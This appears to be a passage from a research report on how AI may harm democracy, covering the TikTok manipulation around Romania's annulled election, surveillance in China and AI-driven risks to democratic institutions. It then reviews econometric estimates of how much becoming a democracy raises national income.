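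VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, describes the campaign in more detail in *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025). It relied mainly on the released notes, press investigations and TikTok's reports. About 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu became very active two weeks before the vote. Organizers on Telegram and Discord gave people ready-made clips and told them how to edit the clips so that TikTok would treat them as original. Others paid more than a hundred influencers to describe an "ideal candidate" without naming one, and coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. One supporter gave at least 381,000 dollars through TikTok gifts to influencers who backed Georgescu.

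People can do all of this with money and fake accounts, without generative AI, which produces text, images or video. AI was involved in a broader sense, because the aim was to fool the algorithm that chooses which videos TikTok users see. Whether that counts as harm from AI depends on the definition, and an assessor who counts recommendation algorithms in this case has to count them everywhere, including in the years before chatbots.

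Nobody has established how many votes the campaign moved. VIGINUM notes that online prominence is not enough to explain why people voted for a candidate. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, did not examine the facts of the case. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) says that the effect of campaign violations on the number of votes is hard to quantify, and that demanding proof of a changed result would be too strict a requirement. It also says that a court acting on its own initiative, as Romania's did, must show the evidence for its decision. The Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH objects in its commentary *Venice Commission* that the court had only the intelligence information.

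The dispute continued in November 2026, when the presidency conceded that the court's evidence had been incomplete but said later checks had confirmed it (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). The presidency's list of grounds for the annulment mentions social media algorithms but no other form of AI. Days later, President Nicușor Dan said the reason for the annulment had been undeclared spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*).

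The evidence of generative AI is more direct for Romania's rerun than for the annulled vote. SpotMedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over* describes research by Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank, which found that in early 2025 political operators used fake accounts and AI-generated posts to make candidates look more popular. This shows that campaigns adopted generative AI, but its effect on votes remains unknown.

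It is hard to tell whether the manipulation or the response to it caused the harm. If the campaign did distort the vote, the annulment protected the election and the harm was the manipulation. If the evidence was too thin, the court overrode more than two million legitimate votes for the winner, and the main damage came from the annulment. In both cases, fear of digital manipulation contributed to the cancellation of an election, and a count of fake videos would miss that harm.

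### Surveillance and protest in China

Governments can also use AI against the people who would hold them to account. The best-known evidence is *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman combined Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest. They found that local authorities bought more of the technology after protests.

It is harder to determine whether the technology reduced protest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might find more protest in places with more cameras. The economists got round this by using the weather, which affects how readily people protest but is outside police control. In places that had bought more facial recognition, weather that favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

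This is considerably better evidence than a correlation between cameras and fewer protests, but only the weather varied naturally. Places that bought a lot of the technology may also have had richer or better organized police forces, which would have suppressed protest without it.

The economists also found that companies that won the contracts produced about 50% more software products over the next two years than before, including products for private customers. These companies also became more likely to export. The economists detected no loss among companies without contracts. One plausible reason for the winners' gains is that government work gives a company data and software that it can reuse commercially.

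So the same surveillance purchases made protest harder and companies more innovative. If the extra innovation raised output, measuring harm only as lost GDP would count the purchases as a benefit. The study does not establish that GDP rose, since the money could have been spent on other things and more software products do not necessarily mean more output. But it describes a way repression and economic success could reinforce each other.

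China was an autocracy throughout, so the study concerns the entrenchment of an existing regime, not the erosion of a democracy. An elected government that wanted to intimidate its opponents could buy similar systems. Independent courts and journalists might stop it, but Chinese data cannot show how effective they would be.

### Wealth and power

Bell and Korinek (2023) argue in *AI's Economic Peril* that AI could weaken democracy by increasing economic inequality. If AI replaces many workers, income shifts from wage earners to the owners of companies and technology. This gives the rich more political influence and makes everyone else less confident that the system works for them. A weaker democracy is less likely to tax the gains from AI and share them, so inequality rises further. Bell and Korinek recommend steering AI towards uses that make workers more productive instead of replacing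 them.

Several steps in the argument could fail. AI might raise wages, or governments might redistribute the gains while they still can. It is also unclear how much inequality a democracy can withstand, since some have remained stable with very unequal incomes. The argument also matters for measurement, because in the scenario that worries Bell and Korinek, output may grow quickly while democracy deteriorates.

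A wider list comes from Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026. They treat government as a loop in which citizens send demands to institutions, the institutions process them, and citizens judge the results. They describe seven ways in which AI could break the loop:

1. Belief homogenization: people rely on similar models, and the range of ideas they express narrows.
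2. Belief reinforcement: personalized chatbots flatter users and harden the views they already hold.
3. Congested bureaucracy: AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read.
4. Epistemic flood: producing plausible content becomes far cheaper than checking it.
5. Unauditable authority: AI systems make too many decisions, too opaquely, for courts and auditors to review.
6. Normative centralization: governments buy AI systems whose developers have already decided which values they follow.
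7. Power concentration: AI replaces people's labour and participation, and with them the leverage that makes governments listen.

The last item resembles what other researchers call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work and decisions.

An epistemic flood does not require spectacular deception. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, automated calls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged an estimated 25,000 voters to save their vote for November. Officials then had to trace the calls and correct the message, which took far more effort than making them. Congested bureaucracy can occur even when every letter to officials comes from a real citizen. Officials who treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares will misjudge public opinion once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds.

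Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven problems are already visible to varying degrees, but that doesn't establish how large they are. The expert probabilities for power centralization don't establish this either, because they are judgments rather than measurements. Some of the problems would be fairly easy to study. An agency could count the submissions it receives, track how long it takes to answer them, and compare agencies that accept AI-written text with others that restrict it. Power concentration is much harder to study, because ordinary people's leverage becomes visible mainly when they try to use it.

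### Where AI may help

The harm should be measured as AI's net effect, because AI can also make democracy work better, for example by correcting false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, somewhat more than the open conversation in their own study moved opinions on basic income. A chatbot's ability to persuade can therefore help it inform people as well as mislead them. Which effect prevails depends on how accurate its claims are. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

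AI may also help people reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system to read a small group's opinions on a divisive question and write a statement the group could endorse. Participants criticized the draft and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The preference is modest, but the system could serve many more groups because it needs no trained mediator.

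Cheap advocacy could help small charities and local campaigners compete with organizations that can afford professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility and also the danger that the best-funded actors will use the strongest systems. Both are predictions so far. The experiments on deliberation and persuasion measure people's opinions over a short period, so the effect on institutions remains uncertain.

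### How much of the decline is due to AI

Democracy was declining well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made generative AI popular. Nord and colleagues calculate the world average of the liberal index in several ways, and the date of its peak depends on the method.

| World average of the liberal index | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10 percent |
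| Weighted by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30 percent |
| Weighted by GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | More than 36 percent |

The number of countries becoming less democratic also rose from 12 in 2005 to 44 in 2025. Recommendation algorithms and facial recognition predate generative AI, so they may have contributed to some of the earlier decline, but they cannot explain why the GDP-weighted average began to fall in 2000.

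An assessor should therefore count only the damage that AI adds. Suppose a country's democracy score fell by 0.05 in the five years before its politicians began to use generative AI and by 0.08 in the five years after. The extra 0.03 might be the effect of AI. It might equally reflect inflation, a war nearby or an autocrat's second term, when the government often faces fewer restraints. AI could also have done more harm than 0.03 if the decline would otherwise have slowed.

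It is hard to isolate AI's effect on democracy by comparing countries. Chatbots reached most of the world within a few years, so there is no large group of similar countries without them, and the countries that use AI most tend to be richer and have stronger institutions. Comparisons within a country are more promising, as the Chinese study demonstrates, because regions share a national government but adopt a technology at different times. These comparisons work best for local outcomes such as protests, and are much less useful for studying changes to a national court or parliament, which affect every region at once.

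The experiments measure opinions and donations, the Romanian inquiries reconstruct one campaign, and the Chinese study measures protest and software. None of them estimates AI's share of the worldwide decline in democracy, so anyone who needs that share has to assume it. If a democracy's score on the liberal index falls by 0.2, assuming a share of 5 percent means attributing 0.01 of the fall to AI, and assuming 30 percent means attributing 0.06. If lost output is proportional to the fall, the higher share gives an estimate six times as large. The effect of weaker institutions on income is a further source of uncertainty.

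## Country panels: does becoming a democracy raise income?

Researchers usually estimate what a country loses when its institutions weaken by starting from the opposite change, from dictatorship to democracy. That change has been more common in recent decades, and economists have studied it for longer. In the early 1990s, most of them thought democracy made little difference to growth. The best-known estimate today is that becoming a democracy raises income by about 20 percent. The findings changed mostly because researchers now make different comparisons.

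### The earlier view

Przeworski and Limongi (1993) reviewed the arguments in *Political Regimes and Economic Growth* and explained that democracy could, in theory, raise or lower growth. Voters who want to consume more may hold back investment, but a ruler whom nobody can remove may plunder the economy. They found that admirers of dictatorship rarely explained why a dictator would care about the distant future, and that admirers of democracy rarely explained why a poor majority would respect the property of the rich. After going through the statistical studies, they concluded that social scientists "know surprisingly little".

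Barro (1994), in *Democracy and Growth*, was one of the first economists to study the question with a regression, which estimates how an outcome moves with one variable while others stay fixed. The outcome was the average yearly growth of GDP per capita in about 100 countries over each of three periods, 1965–75, 1975–85 and 1985–90. The explanatory variables included income at the start of each period, schooling, life expectancy, fertility, government consumption and the rule of law, plus an index of political rights from 0 to 1. The coefficient on political rights was −0.0074, meaning that a country with full political rights grew 0.74 percentage points a year more slowly than an otherwise similar country with none. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone might move an estimate, was 0.0060, so the true effect could easily be zero.

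The answer depended on the control variables. When Barro left out the rule of law, schooling, life expectancy and fertility, the coefficient became +0.0141 and was statistically significant. He took this to mean that democracies happen to have other features that help growth. But if democracy itself leads to more schooling and longer lives, a regression that holds these fixed removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. Barro tested a version of this objection by dropping only female schooling and fertility, and the coefficient stayed negative. Helliwell (1994), in *Empirical Linkages Between Democracy and Economic Growth*, found that a positive indirect effect through education and investment tended to offset a negative but statistically insignificant direct effect, leaving no systematic net effect.

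Barro also found hints that growth rises and then falls as political rights increase, peaking at a score of about 0.47, near the middle of the scale. If that pattern were right, a full democracy that slid back to the middle would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster, and erosion would count as an economic benefit. He called the pattern only a suggestion, and many countries lay far from it.

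All these regressions mainly compared different countries, and Sweden differs from Zaire in more ways than any list of controls can cover. Later researchers followed the same countries before and after a change of regime. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) summarizes one such study, in which Papaioannou and Siourounis (2008) found that yearly growth was about 1 percentage point higher once a new democracy was established.

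### The 2019 study and its equation

The 20 percent estimate comes from *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), which uses yearly data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Economists call data that follow the same countries over time a panel.

The researchers first needed a yes-or-no variable for democracy. Single datasets contain errors, and an error in one year can look like a transition to democracy followed by a reversal. So they counted a country as a democracy only if Freedom House rated it free or partially free and the Polity dataset scored it above zero on a scale from −10 to 10. Where one source had no data, they checked two others. This gave 122 democratizations and 71 reversals, and the share of democracies rose from 31.5 percent in 1960 to 64.1 percent in 2010. The threshold is low enough that the democracies of 2010 include Bangladesh, Kyrgyzstan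 and Nepal. The researchers remark that a democratic North Korea would come to resemble countries like these rather than South Korea.

Their main equation, for country *c* in year *t*, is

*y*(c, t) = *β* × *D*(c, t) + *γ*₁ × *y*(c, t−1) + *γ*₂ × *y*(c, t−2) + *γ*₃ × *y*(c, t−3) + *γ*₄ × *y*(c, t−4) + *α*(c) + *δ*(t) + *ε*(c, t)

- *y* is the logarithm of GDP per capita, so small differences in it are roughly percentages.
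- *D* is 1 if the country is a democracy that year and 0 if it is not.
- *β* is the effect of democracy on income within the same year.
- *γ*₁ to *γ*₄ measure how strongly income in each of the past four years carries over into this year. Economists call these earlier values lags, and a panel equation that includes them a dynamic panel.
- *α* is a constant for each country. It absorbs everything about the country that doesn't change, such as its geography or colonial history.
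- *δ* is a constant for each year. It absorbs whatever affects all countries equally, such as a worldwide recession.
- *ε* is the remainder, meaning all the other shocks to the country's income that year.

The country constants make *β* depend on countries that changed regime. In the *Online Appendix for "Democracy Does Cause Growth"*, Acemoglu and colleagues report that 45 of the 183 countries they coded were always democratic and 45 never were. These 90 countries serve mainly as a comparison for the other 93.

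### Why past income belongs in the equation

Dictatorships tend to fall after economic slumps. According to the online appendix, a dictatorship has an average 1.84 percent chance of democratizing in a given year, and a 10 percent drop in income raises that chance by 1.3 percentage points two years later.

A recession just before a transition can make democracy look better or worse for income than it is. Suppose a country's income falls from 1,000 dollars to 900 in a recession, protesters bring down the regime, and three years later income is back at 1,000, as it would have been anyway. A researcher who compares growth before and after the transition sees a 10 percent fall followed by growth of almost 4 percent a year, and credits democracy for an ordinary recovery. Another researcher compares average income before and after, finds that the country was richer under the dictatorship, and blames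 democracy for the recession. Acemoglu and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since studies of growth rates tended to find positive effects and studies of income levels tended to find none.

Controlling for past income means comparing the new democracy with a country whose income also fell from 1,000 dollars to 900 but which kept its dictator. When the researchers left past income out, the estimated effect of democracy was never positive, whichever of several democracy measures they used. Four years of past income were enough, because four further years added nothing detectable.

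The equation still relies on the strong assumption that, among countries with the same recent income and permanent features, those that democratized would otherwise have grown like the rest. A growing middle class could violate this assumption by both demanding elections and starting businesses. The researchers could not rule this out, but they added controls for factors likely to affect both democratization and growth, including unrest, trade, capital flows and the age of the population. The estimated long-run effect stayed between 14 and 25 percent.

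### From under 1 percent to about 20 percent

The estimate of *β*, the gain in income in the year of the transition, is 0.787 percent, with a standard error of 0.226. The next year, the country gains another 0.787 percent because it is still a democracy. The first gain also grows to 0.97 percent, because a rise in income tends to bring a further rise soon afterwards. Each gain starts to fade after a few years, so the total eventually levels off.

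The final level follows from the equation. Suppose income has settled at a fixed distance Δ above the path it would have followed under dictatorship. Income in each of the past four years was then also higher by Δ, so

Δ = *β* + (*γ*₁ + *γ*₂ + *γ*₃ + *γ*₄) × Δ

and therefore

Δ = *β* / (1 − (*γ*₁ + *γ*₂ + *γ*₃ + *γ*₄))

The four lag coefficients are 1.238, −0.207, −0.026 and −0.043. Their sum, which economists call persistence, is 0.963 when calculated from the unrounded coefficients. The long-run effect is 0.787 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21.2 percent. Applying the equation year by year gives the path from the initial effect to the long-run one.

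| Years after the transition | Gain in income (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10.2 |
| 25 | 16.9 |
| Long run | 21.2 |

These figures are differences in logarithms, which approximate percentage changes less closely as they grow. A long-run gain of 21.2 log points is an increase of 23.7 percent, while a loss of the same size, for a country that loses democracy, is a fall of 19.1 percent. The standard error of the long-run effect is 7.2 log points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 35 log points.

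The comparison is also with a country that never democratizes. That is a rather pessimistic assumption, because a dictatorship that doesn't democratize at one point still has roughly a 37 percent chance of doing so within the next 25 years. When the researchers allowed for this, the gain after 25 years was about a quarter smaller.

The same formula gives the long-run effect implied by Barro's result. In his regressions, countries closed about 2.9 percent of the gap to their long-run income each year, so democracy's yearly effect of −0.0074 implies a long-run loss of 0.0074 / 0.029, or about 26 log points. The confidence interval runs from a loss of nearly half of income to a gain of about 16 percent. Barro's data were too noisy to rule out either a large loss or a moderate gain, so they did not show that democracy has little effect.

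### A small denominator

Dividing by 0.037 magnifies small errors. With *β* fixed at 0.787, the long-run effect would be 15.7 percent at a persistence of 0.95, 26 percent at 0.97, and 39 percent at 0.98. In practice, *β* also changes with the method, as Acemoglu and colleagues' results show.

| Version of the equation | Yearly effect | Persistence | Long-run effect (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lag of income | 0.973 | 0.973 | 35.6 |
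| Two lags | 0.651 | 0.967 | 19.6 |
| Four lags (preferred) | 0.787 | 0.963 | 21.2 |
| Eight lags | 0.887 | 0.960 | 22.0 |
| Four lags, estimated from year-to-year changes | 0.875 | 0.947 | 16.4 |
| Four lags, separate trend for each country | 0.91 | 0.85 | 6.1 |

The last row, which the researchers report in a footnote, is the most troubling. It allows each country its own steady growth rate and counts only departures from that rate as an effect of democracy. The yearly effect is slightly larger than in the preferred version, but the gains fade much faster, so the long-run effect falls by more than two thirds. The regression cannot distinguish between two explanations. Countries that democratized may have been on faster growth paths for other reasons, in which case 21 percent is too high. Or democracy may raise income so gradually that a country's own trend absorbs much of the gain, in which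 case 6 percent is too low.

Persistence could also be higher than 0.963. If it were 1, income gains would never fade and democracy would raise the growth rate permanently. The researchers rejected that case in statistical tests but estimated it anyway, and found that democracy raised growth by about 1.8 percentage points a year, which would make income 45 percent higher after 25 years.

Estimates over a fixed period are somewhat steadier. The long-run effect is 35.6 percent with one lag and 21.2 percent with four, but the effect after 25 years is 17.8 percent with one lag and 16.9 percent with four. An assessor who needs a figure for the next few decades can avoid part of the problem by using the 25-year effect, although the version with country trends would still give a much lower figure.

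### Reweighting the comparison group

The equation assumes that income evolves in the same linear way everywhere. To check whether this assumption drives the result, Acemoglu and colleagues used a method that does not need it. They estimated each dictatorship's chance of democratizing in a given year, called its propensity score, from its income over the previous four years. They then compared countries that democratized with dictatorships that did not, and gave more weight to dictatorships whose income had followed the pattern that usually precedes a transition. A dictatorship with a 10 percent chance of democratizing counts more than five times as much as one with a 2 percent chance.

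Income was about 24 percent higher 20 to 24 years after a transition, with a standard error of 9. Between 5 and 14 years after the transition, the average effect was 3 to 7 percent and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The two groups' incomes did not differ detectably in the years before the transition, which suggests that the weights had accounted for the slump.

Unlike the equation, this method has no country constants, so it assumes that dictatorships with the same recent income do not differ in other ways that affect both their politics and their growth. It also shares the equation's main weakness, which is that a growing middle class would bias the estimate. Their agreement is good evidence that the linear form does not distort the result, but weaker evidence that democracy raises income.

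The online appendix compares two new democracies with countries that had similar incomes. Portugal became a democracy in 1976 and grew by 2.4 percent a year over the next three decades, while the six countries closest to it in income, among them Gabon and Venezuela, averaged 0.5 percent. South Korea grew by 4.7 percent a year in the two decades after 1988, against 2.6 percent for its six closest countries. Over those periods, the gaps add up to about 75 percent more income for Portugal than for its comparison group and about 50 percent more for South Korea, far above the average effect of democracy. Much of the difference must have other causes. Portugal, for example, joined the European Community in 1986, which Gabon could not do. But Portugal could hardly have joined as a dictatorship, so any gain from membership may be partly due to democracy.

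### Waves of democratization

The third strategy is meant to deal with unmeasured causes by using an instrument, a variable that shifts democracy but affects income only through democracy. Transitions often come in regional waves, as in Latin America in the 1980s and in Eastern Europe and Africa after the Soviet Union fell. Acemoglu and colleagues' instrument for each country is the share of democracies among other countries in its region that began the period under the same type of regime. When that share rises by 10 percentage points, the country is about 8 points more likely to be a democracy a year later.

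They then estimated the effect of democracy using only the changes that the regional waves predicted. A middle class that grows in one country alone no longer biases the estimate, because it doesn't affect when the neighbours democratize. The estimated long-run effect was 26.3 percent with one lag of the regional share and 31.5 percent with four.

The method assumes that a regional wave of transitions affects a country's income only by changing whether that country is a democracy. A continent-wide debt crisis could break this assumption by toppling several dictators and depressing growth for a decade. The researchers point out that income shocks cluster by region much less than transitions do. When they added controls for regional trends, income, trade and unrest, their estimates of the long-run effect ranged from 25 to 42 percent.

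However, the standard errors are about 17 percentage points, so the confidence interval for the 31.5 percent estimate runs from −3 to 66 percent. The instrumental-variable estimates support a positive effect and give no sign that the simpler methods overestimate it, but they are too imprecise to distinguish an effect of 10 percent from one of 40 percent.

### How democracy might raise output

To look for ways democracy might raise income, the researchers replaced income as the outcome with possible causes of growth, and kept past income as a control. The table gives the long-run changes they found with the method that produced the 21.2 percent estimate.

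| Outcome | Long-run change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of GDP | +9 percent | 4 |
| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | +16 percent | 7 |
| Primary school enrolment | +22 percent | 8 |
| Secondary school enrolment | +19 percent | 9 |
| Child mortality | −34 percent | 11 |
| Index of economic reform, 0 to 100 | +5.6 points | 2.9 |
| Chance of riots or revolts in a year | −12 points | 3 |
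| Total factor productivity | −3 percent | 4 |

Democracy had no detectable effect on total factor productivity, a rough measure of efficiency that captures the output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital. The income gains seem to come instead from more capital, schooling and health. This fits their slow arrival, since a child who starts school after a transition takes ten years or more to reach the workforce.

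The effects on tax revenue, schooling, reform and child mortality also appeared when the researchers used regional waves of democratisation, but those on investment and unrest became too imprecise to confirm. The regional method produced some implausibly large estimates, such as a 57 percent rise in secondary enrolment. It is unclear whether these changes raised income or followed from it, since a richer country can afford more schools and clinics whatever its politics. Acemoglu told MIT News that many reforms that help growth take away favours that nondemocratic governments had done for their cronies.

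A country that becomes a democracy typically gains elections, checks on the executive and wider political participation together, and *β* measures their combined effect. If AI damaged elections but left schools, clinics and tax collection as they were, the loss of output could be considerably smaller than *β* would imply.

Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that the effect of democracy varies with a country's income, although some critics have argued that democracy helps only rich countries. The effect was larger where more people had secondary schooling. However, the dictatorships in their data had an average income of about $2,000 a head, in 2000 prices, and the democracies about $8,000. Few countries as rich as today's United States have ever changed regime, so applying the estimate to such a country is an extrapolation.

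### Correcting a known bias

Dynamic panels with country constants underestimate persistence, a flaw called Nickell bias. The researcher has to estimate each country's constant from that country's own few decades of data. An unusually good year slightly raises the estimated constant, and it also raises the past income that enters the equation in later years. As a result, some of the income carried over from the past is counted as part of the constant. The bias shrinks as the number of years grows. Acemoglu and colleagues had almost 39 years for the average country, and in their main simulations persistence came out less than 1 percent too low. They estimated that even this could make the long-run effect about 15 percent too small, because of the small denominator.

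Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, examined this bias in part of the same data, 147 countries from 1987 to 2009, where it is larger because there are fewer years. They removed it in two ways. One was to estimate the bias from a formula and subtract it. The other was to estimate the equation separately on each half of the years. Halving the number of years doubles the bias, so taking twice the full-sample estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-sample estimates cancels it. For example, if true persistence were 0.92 and the full-sample estimate were 0.88, each half would give about 0.84, and 2 × 0.88 − 0.84 = 0.92.

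The uncorrected estimate of the long-run effect was 16.1 percent. Correcting it with the formula raised it to 25.9 percent, and correcting it with the split sample raised it to 25.7 percent. The method that works from year-to-year changes has its own bias, and correcting that raised its estimate from 21.0 percent to between 25 and 26.5 percent.

Most of the increase in the long-run effect came from a smaller denominator. The formula raised the yearly effect by a fifth, from 1.89 to 2.27 percent. It also raised the implied persistence from about 0.88 to 0.91, which shrinks the denominator and by itself increases the long-run effect by about a third. The corrected figures are also less precise, with standard errors of 9 to 12.

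The long-run effect is similar to the 2019 result partly by coincidence. Chen and colleagues found a yearly effect more than twice as large as the original 0.787, but gains that fade considerably faster. These differences roughly offset each other in the long run, but the gain would come sooner, with most of it arriving within about 15 years by these figures. An assessor concerned with the next decade would therefore estimate a much larger loss from the shorter panel than from the longer one.

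Chen and colleagues removed a statistical bias but kept the original equation. Their correction cannot test the equation's assumption that new democracies were not already about to grow differently from other countries. The equation also assumes that democracy has the same effect in every country. When Eberhardt relaxed this and another assumption in a later comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, the estimated long-run effect was still positive but only about half as large.

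## Why the growth estimates disagree

Other economists have used Acemoglu and colleagues' public data to redo the 20 percent estimate, changing one assumption at a time. Most still find that democracy raises income, but by less, with long-run estimates between about 4 and 19 percent. Economists who instead compare countries' growth since 2000 find that democracy slows it. Losing a democracy could therefore reduce output a lot, reduce it a little or raise it, depending on which result an assessor trusts.

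### Dropping a few countries

Eberhardt (2019), in *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, first checked how much the result depended on particular countries and years. Some countries have 47 usable years of data and others only five or six, so he removed the countries with the shortest records, then those with slightly longer ones, and so on. Separately, he removed the most recent years one at a time, because the financial crisis of 2007–8 falls near the end of the data.

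In his comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Eberhardt found that the 31.5 percent estimate from regional waves of democratization lost statistical significance once he removed 7 percent of the observations. It also lost significance when he dropped only Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, which supply 60 of about 6,300 observations. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the original estimate was barely significant and was still 29.2 percent after the 7 percent cut. Eberhardt also says that he searched for influential countries and that dropping a few others might restore significance.

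The fall in the size of the estimates is harder to dismiss. The long-run effects were smaller when the sample was limited to the roughly 79 countries with complete records, which supply about 60 percent of both the observations and the regime changes. Only one of these effects was significant even at the 10 percent level, and it was negative (−12.4 percent).

| Method | All countries (percent) | Complete records only (percent) |
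|---|---|---|
| Main equation | 21.2 | 15.6 |
| Main equation, estimated from year-to-year changes | 16.4 | −5.3 |
| Main equation, with bias-corrected instruments | 25.3 | −12.4 |
| Regional waves | 31.5 | 12.8 |

The main equation was the most robust, but its result depended on the years covered. Its estimated long-run effect was 12.5 percent with data ending in 1999 and 1.2 percent with data ending in 1991. Moving the start of the period changed little, so Eberhardt concludes that the years after 2000 account for the result. The timing of democratization could explain at least part of this without any flaw in the equation. Many countries democratized in the early 1990s, and if the gains take decades to arrive, data that stop in 1999 would miss most of them.

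The regional-wave method also gave an estimate of nearly 180 percent on the shorter panel that Chen and colleagues used. It is implausible that democracy almost triples a country's income, or raises it even more, and the figure mainly shows that the method is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

### Different effects in different countries

Eberhardt suspected that the estimates varied because democracy's effect differs between countries. Income shocks also faded faster in the countries he dropped than in those he kept. The main equation allows for neither difference.

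Fitting one average effect to countries with unequal effects undermines the use of instruments. Suppose democracy raises income by 20 percent in one country and not at all in another, and a researcher fits a single effect of 10 percent to both. Whenever the two countries are democracies, income is 10 percent above the equation's prediction in the first and 10 percent below it in the second. These errors appear only when a country is democratic, so a regional wave that makes democracy more likely is related to them and fails the requirement that an instrument be unrelated to the errors.

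Eberhardt instead estimated a separate effect for each country that had changed regime, up to 86 of them, and averaged the results, giving extreme values less weight. For comparison, he used 42 countries that were never democratic. He took their average income in each year as a measure of worldwide conditions and allowed the effect of those conditions to differ for each of the other countries.

The average long-run effect was 6 to 8 percent. It rose to about 10 percent when he controlled for investment and trade, and to about 12 percent in the fullest sample. These estimates stayed fairly stable as he removed countries with short records. When he used a stricter yes-or-no measure of democracy from other political scientists, his methods still gave 8 to 12 percent, while the original methods usually gave insignificant results.

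Eberhardt's estimate may be too low, because dictatorships tend to fall after economic slumps. His version has terms for the first years after a change of regime but, unlike the main equation, none for the country's own past income. A recession around the transition could therefore hide part of what democracy later adds.

An average gain of 10 percent can also hide large differences between countries. Eberhardt's early results suggest that countries that began with low or high literacy gain more than those in between. He found no sign that a country needs earlier experience of democracy to benefit.

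### Worldwide trends that affect countries unequally

The main equation's constant for each year absorbs only what affects all countries equally, and few worldwide changes do. Container shipping and computers probably raised incomes more in South Korea than in Zambia. Economists call such worldwide forces common factors. To allow for them, they replace the year constant with

*λ*(c) × *f*(t)

Here *f* is the common factor in year *t*, such as the state of technology, and *λ* measures how strongly country *c* responds to it.

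If *λ* were the same everywhere, all countries would grow at the same rate in the long run, and the logarithms of their incomes would follow parallel lines. This is the parallel trends assumption. The data in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) make it look doubtful. Across 157 countries between 1950 and 2019, average growth in income per head ranged from −2.3 to 6.7 percent a year, although some of that spread could come from wars or from temporary catching up.

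Wrongly assuming that countries have parallel growth trends inflates the estimated long-run effect of democracy. If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year, country A by 1 percent and country B by 3 percent, because they benefit unequally from technology, then after 40 years A is about 33 percent below the world trend and B about 48 percent above it. An equation with parallel trends allows only a fixed gap plus shocks that fade. It can fit a widening gap only by treating the shocks as almost permanent, so its estimate of persistence is too close to 1. Pesaran and Smith prove that, with enough years of data, the estimated speed at which shocks fade tends to zero whatever the true speed is. The long-run effect of democracy is its yearly effect divided by that speed, so underestimating the speed makes the effect look too large.

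They then re-estimated the 2019 equation. Estimating each country's own response to worldwide trends requires a fairly long record, so they kept only the 148 of 175 countries with at least 24 years of data. Assuming parallel trends, this smaller sample gave almost exactly the original result. They approximated the common factors with the average income and average democracy score across all countries in each year, plus average income in the four previous years, and relaxed the assumptions step by step.

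| What may differ between countries | Yearly effect (percent) | Part of an income gap that closes each year (percent) | Long-run effect (percent) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level only, 175 countries | 0.79 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 7.2 |
| Starting level only, 148 countries | 0.77 | 3.6 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| Also the response to worldwide trends | 0.95 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Also the speed of adjustment | 1.29 | 21.8 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
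| Also the effect of democracy, 73 countries that changed regime | 1.50 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The estimated yearly effect of democracy grew but became less precise. The long-run effect still fell by almost three quarters because income gaps were estimated to close more than four times as fast. None of the last three estimates is significant at the 5 percent level, although the 5.9 percent estimate comes close. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 5.8 percent estimate runs from about −1 to 13 percent.

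Applying the coefficients year by year shows that the two estimates diverge over time. Five years after a transition, the 2019 equation gives a gain of 5.9 percent and the version with unequal trends gives 4.6 percent. After ten years the figures are 10.2 and 5.6 percent, and the second has almost stopped growing. The choice of estimate therefore makes little difference to an assessment covering five years, but a fourfold difference to one covering fifty.

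Acemoglu suggested that the result could be an artefact if a country's own democracy score moved so closely with the worldwide average that the equation could not separate them. Pesaran and Smith tested this by leaving the average out, and the yearly effect fell further, from 0.95 to 0.75 percent, so this explanation fails.

Two other objections seem stronger to me than that one would have been.

 

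Short records bias the estimated persistence downwards, as in the panels that Chen and colleagues corrected. Pesaran and Smith acknowledge that their method has the same flaw, but they expect it to matter little because most of their panels average more than 50 years per country. Their democracy panel, however, averages 40 years, and some countries have only 20. If true persistence were 0.90 instead of the estimated 0.84, the same yearly effect of 0.95 percent would imply a long-run gain of 9.5 percent.

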